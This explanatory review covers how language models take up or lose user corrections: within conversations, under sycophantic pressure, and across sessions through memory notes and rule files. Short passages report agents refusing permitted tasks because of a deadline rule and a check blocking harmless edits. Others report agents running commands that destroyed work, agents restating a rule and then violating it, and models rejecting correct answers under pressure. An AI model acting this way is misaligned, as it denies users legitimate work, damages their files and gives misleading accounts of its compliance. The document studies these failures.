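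In one conversation, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus and then withdrew the suggestion. GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90 and answered that Jairus earns $8 more than Jenny, when the right answer is $6. In another conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 ignored a change that the user had not withdrawn. Greta puts half of a $2,400 paycheck into retirement savings and spends 20% of the paycheck on her car, which the user raised to 21%. Sonnet 5 used 20% and reported that $720 was left instead of $696.

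The share of errors with outdated content is a rough measure, because the automatic check searched the entire reply, including explanations and code comments, and could count a reply that merely mentioned a rejected value. After confirmed changes, the check found no trace of the old requirement in 448 of the 649 errors. By this measure, the models kept to the old requirement in less than a third of these errors and went wrong in some other way in the rest.

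In longer conversations, repeated changes of mind reduced accuracy the most. After the user rejected four suggestions one by one, the average accuracy of four models was 20.8 points below the plain split version, compared with 8.1 points below after four exchanges with harmless questions. When the user made a single decision and then asked harmless questions, four rounds of these questions lowered accuracy by a further 2.7 points after a rejected change and 3.5 points after a confirmed one. Most of the loss in these conversations had therefore occurred by the time the user made the decision.

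The results vary considerably by type of task. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy in maths fell from 76.7% to 64.1% when the user confirmed a change, but in code it was 93% with or without one. The only change in the coding tasks was a new function name, which is a much smaller correction than pointing out a flaw in the program's logic. Claude Sonnet 5 also wrote correct code in 88% of tasks with or without a confirmed new name, but in only 58% when the user just asked two harmless questions about the name. The requirements hadn't changed in that case, so confusion over a change can't explain the drop.

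### A gentler result for revisions

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found that models cope well when revisions are the only difficulty. A simulated user might ask for a restaurant in New York and then decide on Brooklyn. The conversation always ends with the user wanting exactly what the original test question asked for, so its existing answer key still applies. Revising two details lowered GPT 5.5's accuracy on school maths from 99.0% to 97.0%, and on database queries from 80% to 77%. On software bugs, accuracy rose from 86% to 90%, but that is a difference of only two bugs out of 50.

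The models also seemed able to identify the user's current request. When the researchers asked GPT 5.1 to state it at the end of each turn in maths conversations, it was right 98% of the time after one revision and 96% after two.

Accuracy fell more when the user moved on to a related task that used some of the same details. Two such changes of task lowered GPT 5.5's accuracy in maths to 87.5%. In conversations with two new details, two revised details and two changes of task, it fell to 80.5%. All nine models lost between 16% and 23% of their original accuracy in maths in these conversations.

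This seems to conflict with the results of Chen and colleagues, where a confirmed change did more harm. Timing probably explains the difference. When Tack and colleagues tested revisions alone, the user gave every detail at the start and then revised two of them. In the onion task, the user changed the number of bags before mentioning the weight or the price. Models seem to handle a clear change well when they already have the complete task, and less well when the change comes before the user has finished describing it. This explanation is tentative because the studies also used different models. If it is right, an assistant is more likely to handle a corrected date well when the user has already given it everything for the letter than when the user is still explaining what the letter is for.

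### Simulated users

A program plays the user in all of these experiments, either by following a script or by generating messages with a language model. It generally makes few errors. Laban and colleagues checked several hundred conversations by hand and found errors by the simulated user or the other automatic components in fewer than 5% of them. Chen and colleagues found that 98.6% of their simulated user's messages correctly conveyed the intended information.

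The simulated users differ from real ones in ways that could make the problem look either worse or milder than it is. They reveal one fact per message, which is slower than most people would. To see how much this matters, Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into fewer pieces for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and found that two messages were enough to cause the problem. But the simulated users also always eventually supply everything the model needs and rarely go off topic, so Laban and colleagues think their results are more likely to underestimate the problem in real conversations.

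A person who sees the wrong date come back would complain again, probably in sharper words or with a reason. The users in these experiments never do this, so the results don't show how many corrections it takes to get rid of an error. The conversations are also short. The user sends two messages in the repair study, and even Chen and colleagues' longer conversations add at most ten messages to the ones that set out the task. A day's work with a coding agent can involve hundreds of steps and a dozen corrections, some of which affect each other.

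*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on medical conversations based on real patients' questions. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on later ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. This suggests that simulated users are not the only reason quality drops over a conversation. But the patients' follow-up questions may be harder than their opening ones, and the test does not measure whether models take up corrections.

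None of these tests measures extension. Yan and colleagues come closest, because they return to a task after the conversation has moved on, but they give the model the same task again instead of a similar one. To measure extension in the letters example, a tester could correct the delivery date and then ask, in the same conversation, for a second letter with an invoice date in it. The tester would also need a conversation without any correction, as in the calculation of gain, because the assistant might have written the invoice date day-first anyway, for instance if the supplier's address is in Leeds.

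## Why a corrected error returns, and when a model should hold its ground

The wrong date reappeared in the supplier's letter even though the user's correction was still in the context. This can happen because a correction adds text to the context without removing the error.

When the user asks for the sentence about parking, the harness sends the model the whole conversation: the first draft with 10/12/2026, the user's remark, the draft with 12/10/2026 and the draft with the friendlier opening. Nothing marks the first draft as obsolete. The model writes the new letter one token at a time, and everything in the context can influence each token. When the model reaches the date, the remark and the later drafts make it more likely to put the day first, while the first draft, and perhaps the model's weights, make it more likely to put the month first. The model usually follows the correction,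 but it can return to the old format in any later reply. If it does so once, the next reply starts from a context with two wrong drafts.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked for such carry-over in 150 conversations from public chat logs. They had GPT-5.2 write 729 replies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 104 of them (14.3%) for repeating something harmful from an earlier reply. In 39 of these, the most common type, the reply stuck to an earlier assumption or format and missed the user's latest instruction. In one conversation, the user asked for code using a method called UMAP and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model switched methods but kept a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug.

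In *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), GPT-4o classified wrong final answers by cause and attributed more than 70% to 90% of them to earlier replies. Such a label shows that an earlier reply was faulty or misleading, but not that the final answer would have been right without it. Testing that requires changing the earlier reply and rerunning the conversation.

### Conversations without the earlier replies

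Li and colleagues repeated the split-instruction experiment with five models. They then took the finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. On tasks with a clear pass or fail, this fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations (50.9%) but made 195 of 1,329 successful ones fail (14.7%). The pass rate rose from 69% to 75%.

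In a subset of 264 conversations, replacing the model's earlier replies with a single word raised scores by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, and replacing them with filler of the same length raised scores by 0.068, so the shorter context does not explain the improvement. Without the earlier replies, scores rose by 0.223 on function-calling tasks but fell by 0.133 on code, perhaps because the user's later messages build on code the model has already written.

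Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one edit improved the final score. On average, though, 57.6% of the edits in a conversation changed nothing and 10.8% did harm. It hardly mattered how far back the reply was. Some of the improvements were luck. When they ran 60 of the edits with the largest effects three times each, only 43 gave a consistent result (help, harm or no change).

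When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with random encyclopedia text or code of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 flagged cases they retested. This rules out length as the cause, but the errors would be expected to disappear anyway, since the replacement also removed the mistakes that could be carried over. Their main comparison better shows what users would lose. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered real users' messages with either the full conversation or a reduced version of it, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better.

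Other researchers cite this study for the claim that one can sometimes drop all of the assistant's earlier turns without loss. The word "sometimes" matters because, in the main comparison, dropping them slightly lowered quality, although the replies stayed equally on topic. The results were often about even in two variants, one where the models read their own earlier replies instead of those in the logs, and one where the judge saw only the user's side. One-sentence summaries of the earlier replies worked best and often beat the full text. Deleting the user's messages too made the replies much worse, even though 36.4% of the later messages made sense on their own.

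An assistant's earlier replies also help a model understand what the user is referring to. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested whether models could notice when a user's requests contradicted each other. The models did best when given only the beginning and end of each earlier reply.

Keeping only the latest part of a conversation is a poor way to remove a bad pattern. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes maze agents whose context began with a useless loop of right and left moves. Agents that kept a window of recent steps scored 3.1, while agents whose context the harness clipped scored 32.8. A plausible reason is that the recent steps were already copies of the loop.

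### Finding the turn that went wrong

If some earlier replies help and others harm, a good repair depends on finding the harmful ones. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, October 2026) presents a method for this called Loci. It deals with conversations in which an assistant asks questions to find out what the user wants, misreads an answer, and learns that something is wrong only much later, when the user rejects its proposal. The rejection doesn't show which answer the assistant misread.

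In their example, an assistant asks a traveller about departure times. The traveller replies "Not before 6 p.m.", but the assistant records a departure before 6 p.m. Suppose it also correctly records that the flight must be direct and cost under €300. It proposes a flight that fits all three records, and the traveller rejects it, leaving two other flights.

Loci asks of each remaining flight how many records would have to be wrong if this were the flight the traveller wanted. Suppose that each record has a 90% chance of being right. A flight then gets a factor of 0.9 for every record it fits and 0.1 for every record it contradicts. (The full formula also weights how likely each kind of misreading is.)

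| Flight | Fits "before 6 p.m." | Fits "direct" | Fits "under €300" | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 7 p.m., direct, €250 | no | yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 90% |
| B: 9 a.m., one stop, €400 | yes | no | no | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 10% |

A record's score is the total probability of the flights it rules out. The time record rules out flight A and scores 90%, while the other two rule out flight B and score 10% each. The scores add up to more than 100% because several records can be wrong at once.

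The repair depends on the highest score. If it is low, the assistant keeps its records and continues. If it is in the middle, the assistant asks the user to confirm the record with that score, which takes one exchange. If it is high, the assistant deletes the record without asking. The procedure then moves on to the remaining records. Morosini and colleagues chose the two thresholds on one part of their data and tested them on another.

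Most of the tests used the game Twenty Questions, where a player finds a hidden item by asking yes-or-no questions. In one version the researchers planted the misreadings, so they knew where the errors were. When half of the turns contained a misreading, Loci's top suspect was a real error in 74.4% of failed games. A simpler method, which counts how many candidates each deletion would bring back, was right in 62.8%. When there were few errors, the two methods performed about equally well.

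The table shows how many further exchanges the assistant needed on average after its first failure.

| Test | Start afresh | Confirm the latest answers first | Loci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, planted errors | 63.8 | 13.8 | 10.0 |
| The same with 200 bird species | 428.4 | 25.8 | 20.5 |
| Twenty Questions in free conversation | 41.8 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| Hotel and similar bookings, planted errors | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

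Starting afresh did badly in the games because the assistant lost all its correct answers and could also misread the new ones. In the bookings, starting afresh did nearly as well as Loci, because one direct question, such as which part of town the user prefers, recovered a lost detail. Deleting every suspect without asking worked even better there than the full method.

Loci needs a list of everything the user might want, and it assumes that the user doesn't change her mind and confirms records reliably. The conversations used small models, with Llama 3.1 8B playing both assistant and user in the free version. The supplier's letter doesn't need such a method because the user named the fault, but the method would be useful if she had written only "No, that's still not right" after six rounds of changes.

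### Repeating, restating or starting afresh

A user whose correction hasn't lasted can repeat it, restate the whole task, or open a new conversation. Repeating it puts a fresh copy of the rule near the end of the context but leaves the wrong drafts in place. These experiments don't show how often a second correction succeeds, but the single-reply edits suggest that it won't always be enough, because old replies influenced the outcome about as much as recent ones.

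Restating the task has better support. Models do worse when a task arrives in pieces, but most of that loss disappears when one message contains all the pieces. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier system, ERGO, that rewrites the user's messages into a single prompt and leaves out the assistant's replies. Models did better in maths and coding with the rewritten prompt than with the full conversation, though only in artificial conversations. The restatement should contain only the final requirements, because mentioning old ones lowers accuracy even in a single message.

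A new conversation removes the wrong drafts, but it also removes everything the user has settled with the assistant, and the losses in the Twenty Questions games show how much harm this can do. The best-supported choice is to start a new conversation and carry over the settled work. The user pastes in the latest correct letter and asks for the parking sentence with all dates day-first. For code, the user should also paste in the current version of the program. If the conversation has settled more than the user can easily write down, selective repair is probably better.

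### Dropping a right answer

All of this assumes that the user is right. Suppose the supplier has confirmed 12 October, but the user misremembers and tells the assistant that the delivery is on the 13th. If the assistant changes the date, it introduces an error. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives up a correct answer, or accepts a false claim, because a user disagrees.

*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 problems about the forces in trusses, the triangular frames that hold up roofs and bridges. Thirteen models first tried the problems themselves. They then saw a student's correct solution and a message in which the student insisted it was wrong and asked where the mistake was. On the problems they had solved, the models rejected the student's correct work in 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 50.0% (GLM-5.3-Flash) of cases.

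A model's skill at solving the problems only loosely predicted whether it would stand by a correct solution. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed only 78.0% of the correct solutions, while Claude Fable 5.1 solved 86.0% and confirmed 92.5%. The student's message said that friends, professors and the textbook's answer key had all got a different result, which a human tutor would also take seriously, at least until she had redone the calculation. The researchers never asked a neutral question about correct work, so some of the rejections may not have been caused by pressure.

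Many measurements of sycophancy count how often a model changes its answer. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), ten models in an early experiment changed 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?" Such counts include wrong answers that the model corrected. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured changes to right and wrong answers separately, using an arithmetic task in which a program updates two counters over several rounds. When the user mildly disputed an answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 65.2 percentage points more often than right ones. When the user asserted the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones.

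The form of the pressure also affects which models seem easily swayed. Huang and Zhang gave ten models short moral dilemmas. They found that how much a model shifted when the user stated the opposite opinion was almost unrelated to how much it shifted when the user questioned its answer. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often after a confident opinion and 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge.

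### One hundred objections

Suppose an assistant receives 100 objections to its answers, and 70 are justified. Each justified objection supplies the right answer, and each of the other 30 would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

| What the assistant does | Right answers from 70 justified objections | Right answers from 30 unjustified ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 70 | 0 | 70 |
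| Never yields | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Judges each objection with 80% accuracy | 56 | 24 | 80 |

The assistant that always yields obeys every correction but learns nothing about the subject. Its answers are exactly as good as the user's objections, and without the user it could make the same 70 mistakes again. If it also saved every correction as a note, 30 of its notes would be false.

Judging each objection helps only if the assistant does it accurately enough. At 65% accuracy, it would end with 65 right answers, fewer than if it always yielded. How well always yielding works depends on how many objections are justified. If only 30 of the 100 were, always yielding would give 30 right answers, never yielding would give 70, and judging with 80% accuracy would still give 80.

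Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a rule for challenges that contain no new information. If a is the share of answers that were right before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k the share of right answers it drops, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak

In the example, a is 0.3, c is 0.8 and k is 0.2, so accuracy rises by 0.56 − 0.06 = 0.50, from 30 right answers to 80. Challenging the model raises accuracy as long as a is below c/(c + k). A model that is nearly always right at first has more right answers to lose when questioned. Lee measured small open models on multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-4B, given enough room to reply, answered 66.0% correctly at first, then corrected 43.2% of its errors and dropped 13.6% of its right answers, for a gain of 5.7 percentage points.

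A model that yields less often is not necessarily better at judging which corrections are right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested models with claims that contradicted their answers, half of which were true. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the claims when they came from the user and 27% when they came from a source the prompt described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively. Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Sonnet 5, but also harder to correct.

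If each model yielded to justified and unjustified objections at the same rate, Sonnet 5 (which yields 78% of the time) would give about 61 right answers in the example, and Opus 5 (21%) would give about 38. If only 30 objections were justified, the totals would swap. These figures are illustrations, because each published rate averages over true and false claims.

Training a model to yield less can also make it reject useful corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep right answers under pressure. On a fact-checking test, the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave in fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it accepted real evidence against its wrong answers fell by about 50. Training for both resistance to pressure and openness to evidence helped only partly. Applied to the 100 objections,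 with evidence behind the 70 justified ones, these changes would lower the total from about 59 right answers to about 31. This estimate is rough because it combines starting rates from one part of the data with changes from another.

### Checking without outside help

An assistant that could find its own mistakes would need fewer objections. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues argued that models couldn't do this, and later papers cite the work for the finding that models often fail to correct themselves without outside feedback. Morosini and colleagues, citing other research, add that models can often fix an error once told where it is. Finding the error seems to be harder. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to pick out its own misreadings in the free games, recovery took 41.1% fewer exchanges on average with the misreadings Loci picked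 out than with those the model picked out.

Part of the difficulty is that models are less likely to point out an error that appears to be their own. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) showed models the same wrong claim word for word and changed only its label. Models pointed out the error 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the label attributed the claim to an outside source, such as a user or a stored memory, than when it presented the claim as the model's own thought. The difference was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject. This suggests that many of the models could recognise the error but did not treat their own earlier text as something to check.

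Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are somewhat better at correcting their errors. Lee's experiment indicates that room to work matters, although its models ran with their reasoning mode switched off. Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and lost 1.3 points of accuracy overall when its reply to a challenge was limited to 96 tokens. It corrected the 43.2% mentioned above when the limit was 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models have this room by default, which may help explain why the DeepSeek model in the repair study fixed so many of its errors.

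These corrections still followed a challenge, even if it contained no hint of the right answer. Sonnet 4.6 could check its answers but rarely did so until someone expressed doubt. When Huang and Zhang merely asked it to answer again, it visibly recalculated in 15% of its replies. After most kinds of polite pressure, it did so in 70% to 91%, and at least 84.6% of those replies reached the right answer.

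A written calculation can also make a model less likely to give up a mistake. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer with one they had composed, sometimes with a full calculation attached. A correct calculation made the model much less likely to abandon a right answer under pressure. A calculation with one faulty round made it 29 to 41 points less likely to give up a wrong answer when the user questioned it. The effect on right answers was unclear on a fresh set of problems, and Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse when the user stated the opposite answer. In this experiment, then, the error was harder to remove when the user corrected only the result and the faulty calculation stayed in the conversation.

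## Mistakes repeated in later sessions

Opening a new conversation removes a wrong draft or a faulty calculation from the model's context, but it also removes the user's correction, so the model can make the same mistake again.

A mistake repeats across sessions if a user corrects it in one session and the same system makes it again in a later session where the correction still applies. If the user has asked for the day first in dates, except for American customers, a month-first date in a letter to Chicago is not a repetition. Anyone counting repetitions also has to decide how similar two mistakes must be. If the first mistake was a wrong delivery date, a strict count would include only another wrong delivery date, while a looser one would also include a wrong invoice date.

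### Five points of failure

A correction made on Monday improves Tuesday's letter only if someone records it, the harness puts the record into the model's context, and the model follows it. Any of these steps can fail. Even if they all work, the lesson can cause errors when the model applies it too widely or when the lesson is no longer true.

Often nobody records the lesson because the user never states it. If a user corrects a date in a letter by hand before sending it, the harness has no correction to save. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to conversational agents, found that a common first reaction to a bad reply was to rephrase or repeat the request, which one participant did "out of sheer laziness". Participants mostly commented on the latest reply and gave just enough feedback to move the task forward. Some inexperienced users gave up because they didn't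 know they could give feedback.

A recorded lesson can also fail to reach the context, because some memory systems load only the notes that a search finds relevant to the request. For example, a user's instruction to a coding agent to delete temporary files before finishing applies to almost every task but resembles none of them, so a search based on "fix the login page" can easily miss it. Mem0, a widely used memory system, returned at most five of its 121 records per task in one experiment. With that limit, a note about dates could be left out because five notes about the supplier ranked higher.

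The model may also have the lesson in its context and not follow it. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes agents that predicted hours for jobs that took minutes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a rule that mechanical tasks normally take one to five minutes. When he later tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, it estimated at least twice the real time in two of three runs without the rule and in two of three with it.

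The same repository has an example of a lesson applied too widely. After agents ran commands that destroyed work, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a program that blocks such commands. It also blocked a harmless edit to the documentation because the edit quoted a forbidden command. Users report similar problems with notes. One says, anecdotally, that Kimi K2.5 treats notes at the start of its context as important even when they are irrelevant, and keeps bringing up a note that Claude ignores.

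Finally, the system can follow a lesson that is no longer true. One of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's agents quoted a decision from an old log entry, although a newer entry had reversed that decision. In the letters example, the company might switch in January to writing dates as 2026-10-12. An assistant that still followed the day-first note would then get every date wrong.

A lesson takes effect only if it is recorded, retrieved and followed. If each step independently succeeds 80% of the time, the lesson takes effect in about 51% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Perfect retrieval would raise this only to 64%.

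### How often models follow a rule in their context

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, separated the last two of these steps. In 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months, they found 142 cases where they could match a correction with agent behaviour that violated it. From these cases they built 19 new tasks that did not mention the user's preference, with 29 checks on cleanup, workflow and style. They then tested six models on the tasks under five conditions.

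| What the agent had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories found by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, with checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

The agents failed 45% of the checks even with all the rules in the context, where the failures couldn't come from recording or retrieval. They would have passed 31.6% without any rules, so the rules produced only about a third of the possible improvement. Giving the agents only the relevant rules made no real difference, which suggests that the other rules weren't hurting performance. In many failures, the agent acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in its plan, then delivered work that didn't follow it.

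The result may be too pessimistic for ordinary rules, because Zhou and colleagues chose preferences that had caused recurring friction. The tasks therefore overrepresent mistakes that models tend to make. The preferences also come from a single user.

The best condition defined when each rule applied and what counted as breaking it, then checked the agent's work against those criteria. Some rules can't be checked reliably. In a letter that uses day-first dates, a simple program could reject 10/25/2026 because there is no 25th month, but it would accept 10/12/2026, which is a valid date either way, unless it knew which day the user meant.

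### Notes that are out of date

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when something they were told earlier is no longer true. In one example, a user says he cycles to work every day and asks about gear. Months later he says he broke his leg playing basketball, without mentioning the bicycle. An assistant that then plans his commute shouldn't suggest cycling.

The test has 400 such scenarios. In some, the new information concerns the same fact as the old, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for an apartment in Portland. In others, a change in one fact undermines another, as with the broken leg. Language models wrote the conversations and human experts revised them. Chao and colleagues placed the two relevant conversations among unrelated ones, for a total of up to 150,000 tokens, and asked three questions about each scenario. The first is whether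 the old fact still holds. The second is worded as if it does ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"). The third is an ordinary request, such as a commute plan for the week. The table averages the results over both kinds of scenario.

| System | Direct question | Question that assumes the old fact | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
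| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the existing systems, but it usually accepted outdated assumptions in users' questions. This is a serious weakness for an assistant because people's requests often contain assumptions. On direct questions, the model scored 92% when the new information concerned the same fact and 69% when the change was indirect.

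Chao and colleagues examined where failures arose in one memory system, LightMem. For ordinary requests, its search missed the new information in 32.2% of cases. When the search found it, the reply still failed to act on it 78.6% of the time, which is about 53 of every 100 requests overall. LightMem could also have corrected its notes earlier, when the new information came in. The matching old note was among the three entries it recalled in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old notes for an update.

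Corrections are usually easier to handle than these scenarios because the user states the change outright, as in "we write the year first now." Some of the scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in his boot. The expected answer is that he has moved away, but he might just be on holiday. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro date from early 2026, and newer models may do better.

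Chao and colleagues built a prototype that checks whether old notes still hold as soon as new information arrives, rather than waiting for a question. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, though the score on ordinary requests was only 37.5%. Deleting an outdated note is not always the right repair, because the note may still be valid as a historical record (*PACMI*, 2026). For example, the old date format still matters to someone reading last year's letters.

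### Why old rules pile up

People rarely delete the instructions they have given their agents. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced 247,694 instructions through the change histories of instruction files in 1,867 GitHub repositories. Over a file's lifetime, the number of instructions more than tripled (+226%), and the median file ended with 39. Of the instructions that disappeared, 67.2% did so in commits (saved sets of changes) that removed at least three quarters of a file. In 52 files with such a rewrite, the median instruction count fell by 73.1% and then grew by 4.8% per commit, compared with 2.8% before the rewrite.

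Chakrabarti found that maintainers were less likely to delete older instructions, even though these have had more time to become outdated. Excluding wholesale rewrites, an instruction's chance of deletion fell by half about every 3.1 commits.

Suppose a new instruction has a 6% chance of deletion at the next commit, and this chance halves every three commits. The chances at all commits add up to only about 29%, however long the file exists, so about 74% of instructions are never deleted individually. Chakrabarti's estimate from the real files is 74.5%. If people keep adding instructions at a steady rate, the file therefore grows without limit until someone rewrites it.

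Chakrabarti calls this catastrophic remembering, and explains it by the loss of the reasons behind the instructions. Someone who doesn't know why a rule exists can only find out whether it is needed by removing it and seeing what goes wrong. Testing the rules one at a time isn't enough, because two rules may prevent the same mistake, which would then appear only when both are removed. A complete test of 39 rules would have to try all 2³⁹ combinations, about 550 billion, so it is easier to leave the rules in.

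Some of the field data fit this explanation. People deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, presumably because they were more likely to remember the reason for them. Only 0.9% of instructions included a reason, and maintainers rewrote files containing those instructions 33% less often. Careful maintainers may both record reasons and rewrite files less often, so Chakrabarti also ran an experiment.

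In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to discover hidden requirements, such as a number of paragraphs, by writing instructions and seeing which of the resulting texts failed. In one version, it could attach a comment to each instruction, recording the failure that prompted it. After 51 rounds, the file with comments had 1.4% more instructions than the original, and the file without them had 211.3% more. Both versions met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, while the original instructions met 85.6%. So the comments kept the file short but didn't help the model discover more requirements. Without comments, more capable models accumulated more instructions. After 15 rounds, Opus 5 had 6.7 times as many as the original and Haiku had 1.7 times as many.

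In a small test on real repositories, the version with comments also followed instructions somewhat better (44.2% against 37.6%). For the date format, the note would be "dates day-first, because a supplier misread 10/12", so a later reader could tell whether the reason still applies.

How much a long file hurts is less clear. Chakrabarti cites research in which models follow instructions less well as the number of instructions grows. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an experiment with 1,650 sessions that found no statistically significant effect of file length, order or conflicting instructions. Even if length has no effect, a wrong rule can mislead the model.

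### Six weeks in one repository

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi keeps notes and scripts for his job search, language study and paperwork in a private repository, which three agent tools edited daily. From 4 September 2026, his fixed policy was to add a written rule or an automatic check, and log the reason, whenever an agent made a mistake that could plausibly happen again. Agents needed his approval to change any rule. He then studied the six weeks up to 15 October.

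His ledger lists 118 failures. One model extracted them from the change history, logs and his diary and classified them. A second model classified them without access to the first model's labels, and he settled the disagreements. The fix was a written rule in 23 cases and code in 38. In the other 57, someone corrected the faulty document but added no lesson.

The same kind of failure recurred after the fix in 39 cases. In 8 cases it did not recur for at least a week, and in 71 the outcome is unknown, mostly because less than a week had passed. The recurrence rate is at least 33% of all failures, or 83% of those with a known outcome. The higher figure is probably inflated, because a recurrence can show up the next day while its absence takes a week to establish. The ledger's totals group recurrences by type of failure, not type of fix, so they don't show how often a mistake recurred despite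 a written rule.

The largest group, with 48 failures, was stale documentation, such as a file that gives the wrong number of agent skills after someone has added one. Stale documentation recurred in 13 cases. Each check stopped one form of the problem, but a different form appeared within one to nine days. Of the 48 failures, 35 came from two audits on a single day, so the size of the group partly reflects the effort spent looking.

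Models found only some of the stale statements. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had three models search a copy of the repository that contained 47 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, finding an average of 49.6% per run. All nine runs, three per model, missed the same 12. These results are a favourable estimate of the models' ability, because an earlier automated audit had already found 22 of the 47. The models raised few false alarms.

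Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also tested whether old fixes were still necessary. He made two copies of the repository as it was at the time of a past failure, one with the fix and one without, and gave Sonnet 5.5 the original task three times in each. The table shows how often the failure happened again.

| Past failure | Fix | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong counts after adding a skill | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
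| Quoting a reversed decision | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Em-dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Destroying unsaved work | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Inflated time estimate | Written rule | Task declined | Task declined |

The study's title suggests that many rules outlast their purpose, but the replays provide evidence of at most one such rule. Only the test with the reversed decision removed a written rule and put the agent in the situation the rule was for. In the cover letter test, both copies still contained a written ban on em-dashes. In the test with unsaved work, the agent never tried the dangerous command, so the check had nothing to block.

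Even the one rule may still be useful. A mistake that happens in a third of runs would not appear in any of three runs about 30% of the time. The original failures also happened with other models, mainly Claude Opus, so the improvement may not come from an upgrade.

The refusals were an unintended effect of another rule, which told agents to put off non-essential work when a deadline was close. The replays used old copies of the repository but the computer's current date, which made the deadlines look imminent. Sonnet 5.5 refused the time-estimate task in all six runs and the skill task in one.

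Meanwhile the total text of the rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi manually cut about a third of it, but it then grew by another 27% before the study ended.

A single private repository can show that a kind of failure occurs and how it happens, but not how common it is elsewhere. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi wrote most of the fixes, chose the failures to replay and made the final decisions on classification, and other researchers can't inspect the private records. Mistakes that he corrected only in chat don't appear in the ledger. The replay method is easier to use elsewhere. All 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so a company could test its own rules this way whenever it switches to a new model.

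### How often users repeat a correction

No one seems to have published a count of how often users have to repeat a correction in a later session, although this is the most basic measure of the problem.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) records corrections in real coding sessions but doesn't match them across sessions. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. In sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A model classified each message using the conversation before it, so it couldn't tell whether the user had made the same complaint in an earlier session. These volunteers were also early adopters, and other developers may behave differently.

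Related studies do not measure how often agents repeat corrected mistakes in later sessions. *SWE-Together* (2026) counts the corrections an agent needs per task and adds a fifth of a point for each milder nudge. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) separately labels replies in which the user repeats something, but only within a single session. The transcripts behind the 29 checks come closest, because Zhou and colleagues chose preferences that had caused repeated friction. But the transcripts cover one user, and the 142 cases do not give a rate because nobody counted how often the agent followed a correction.

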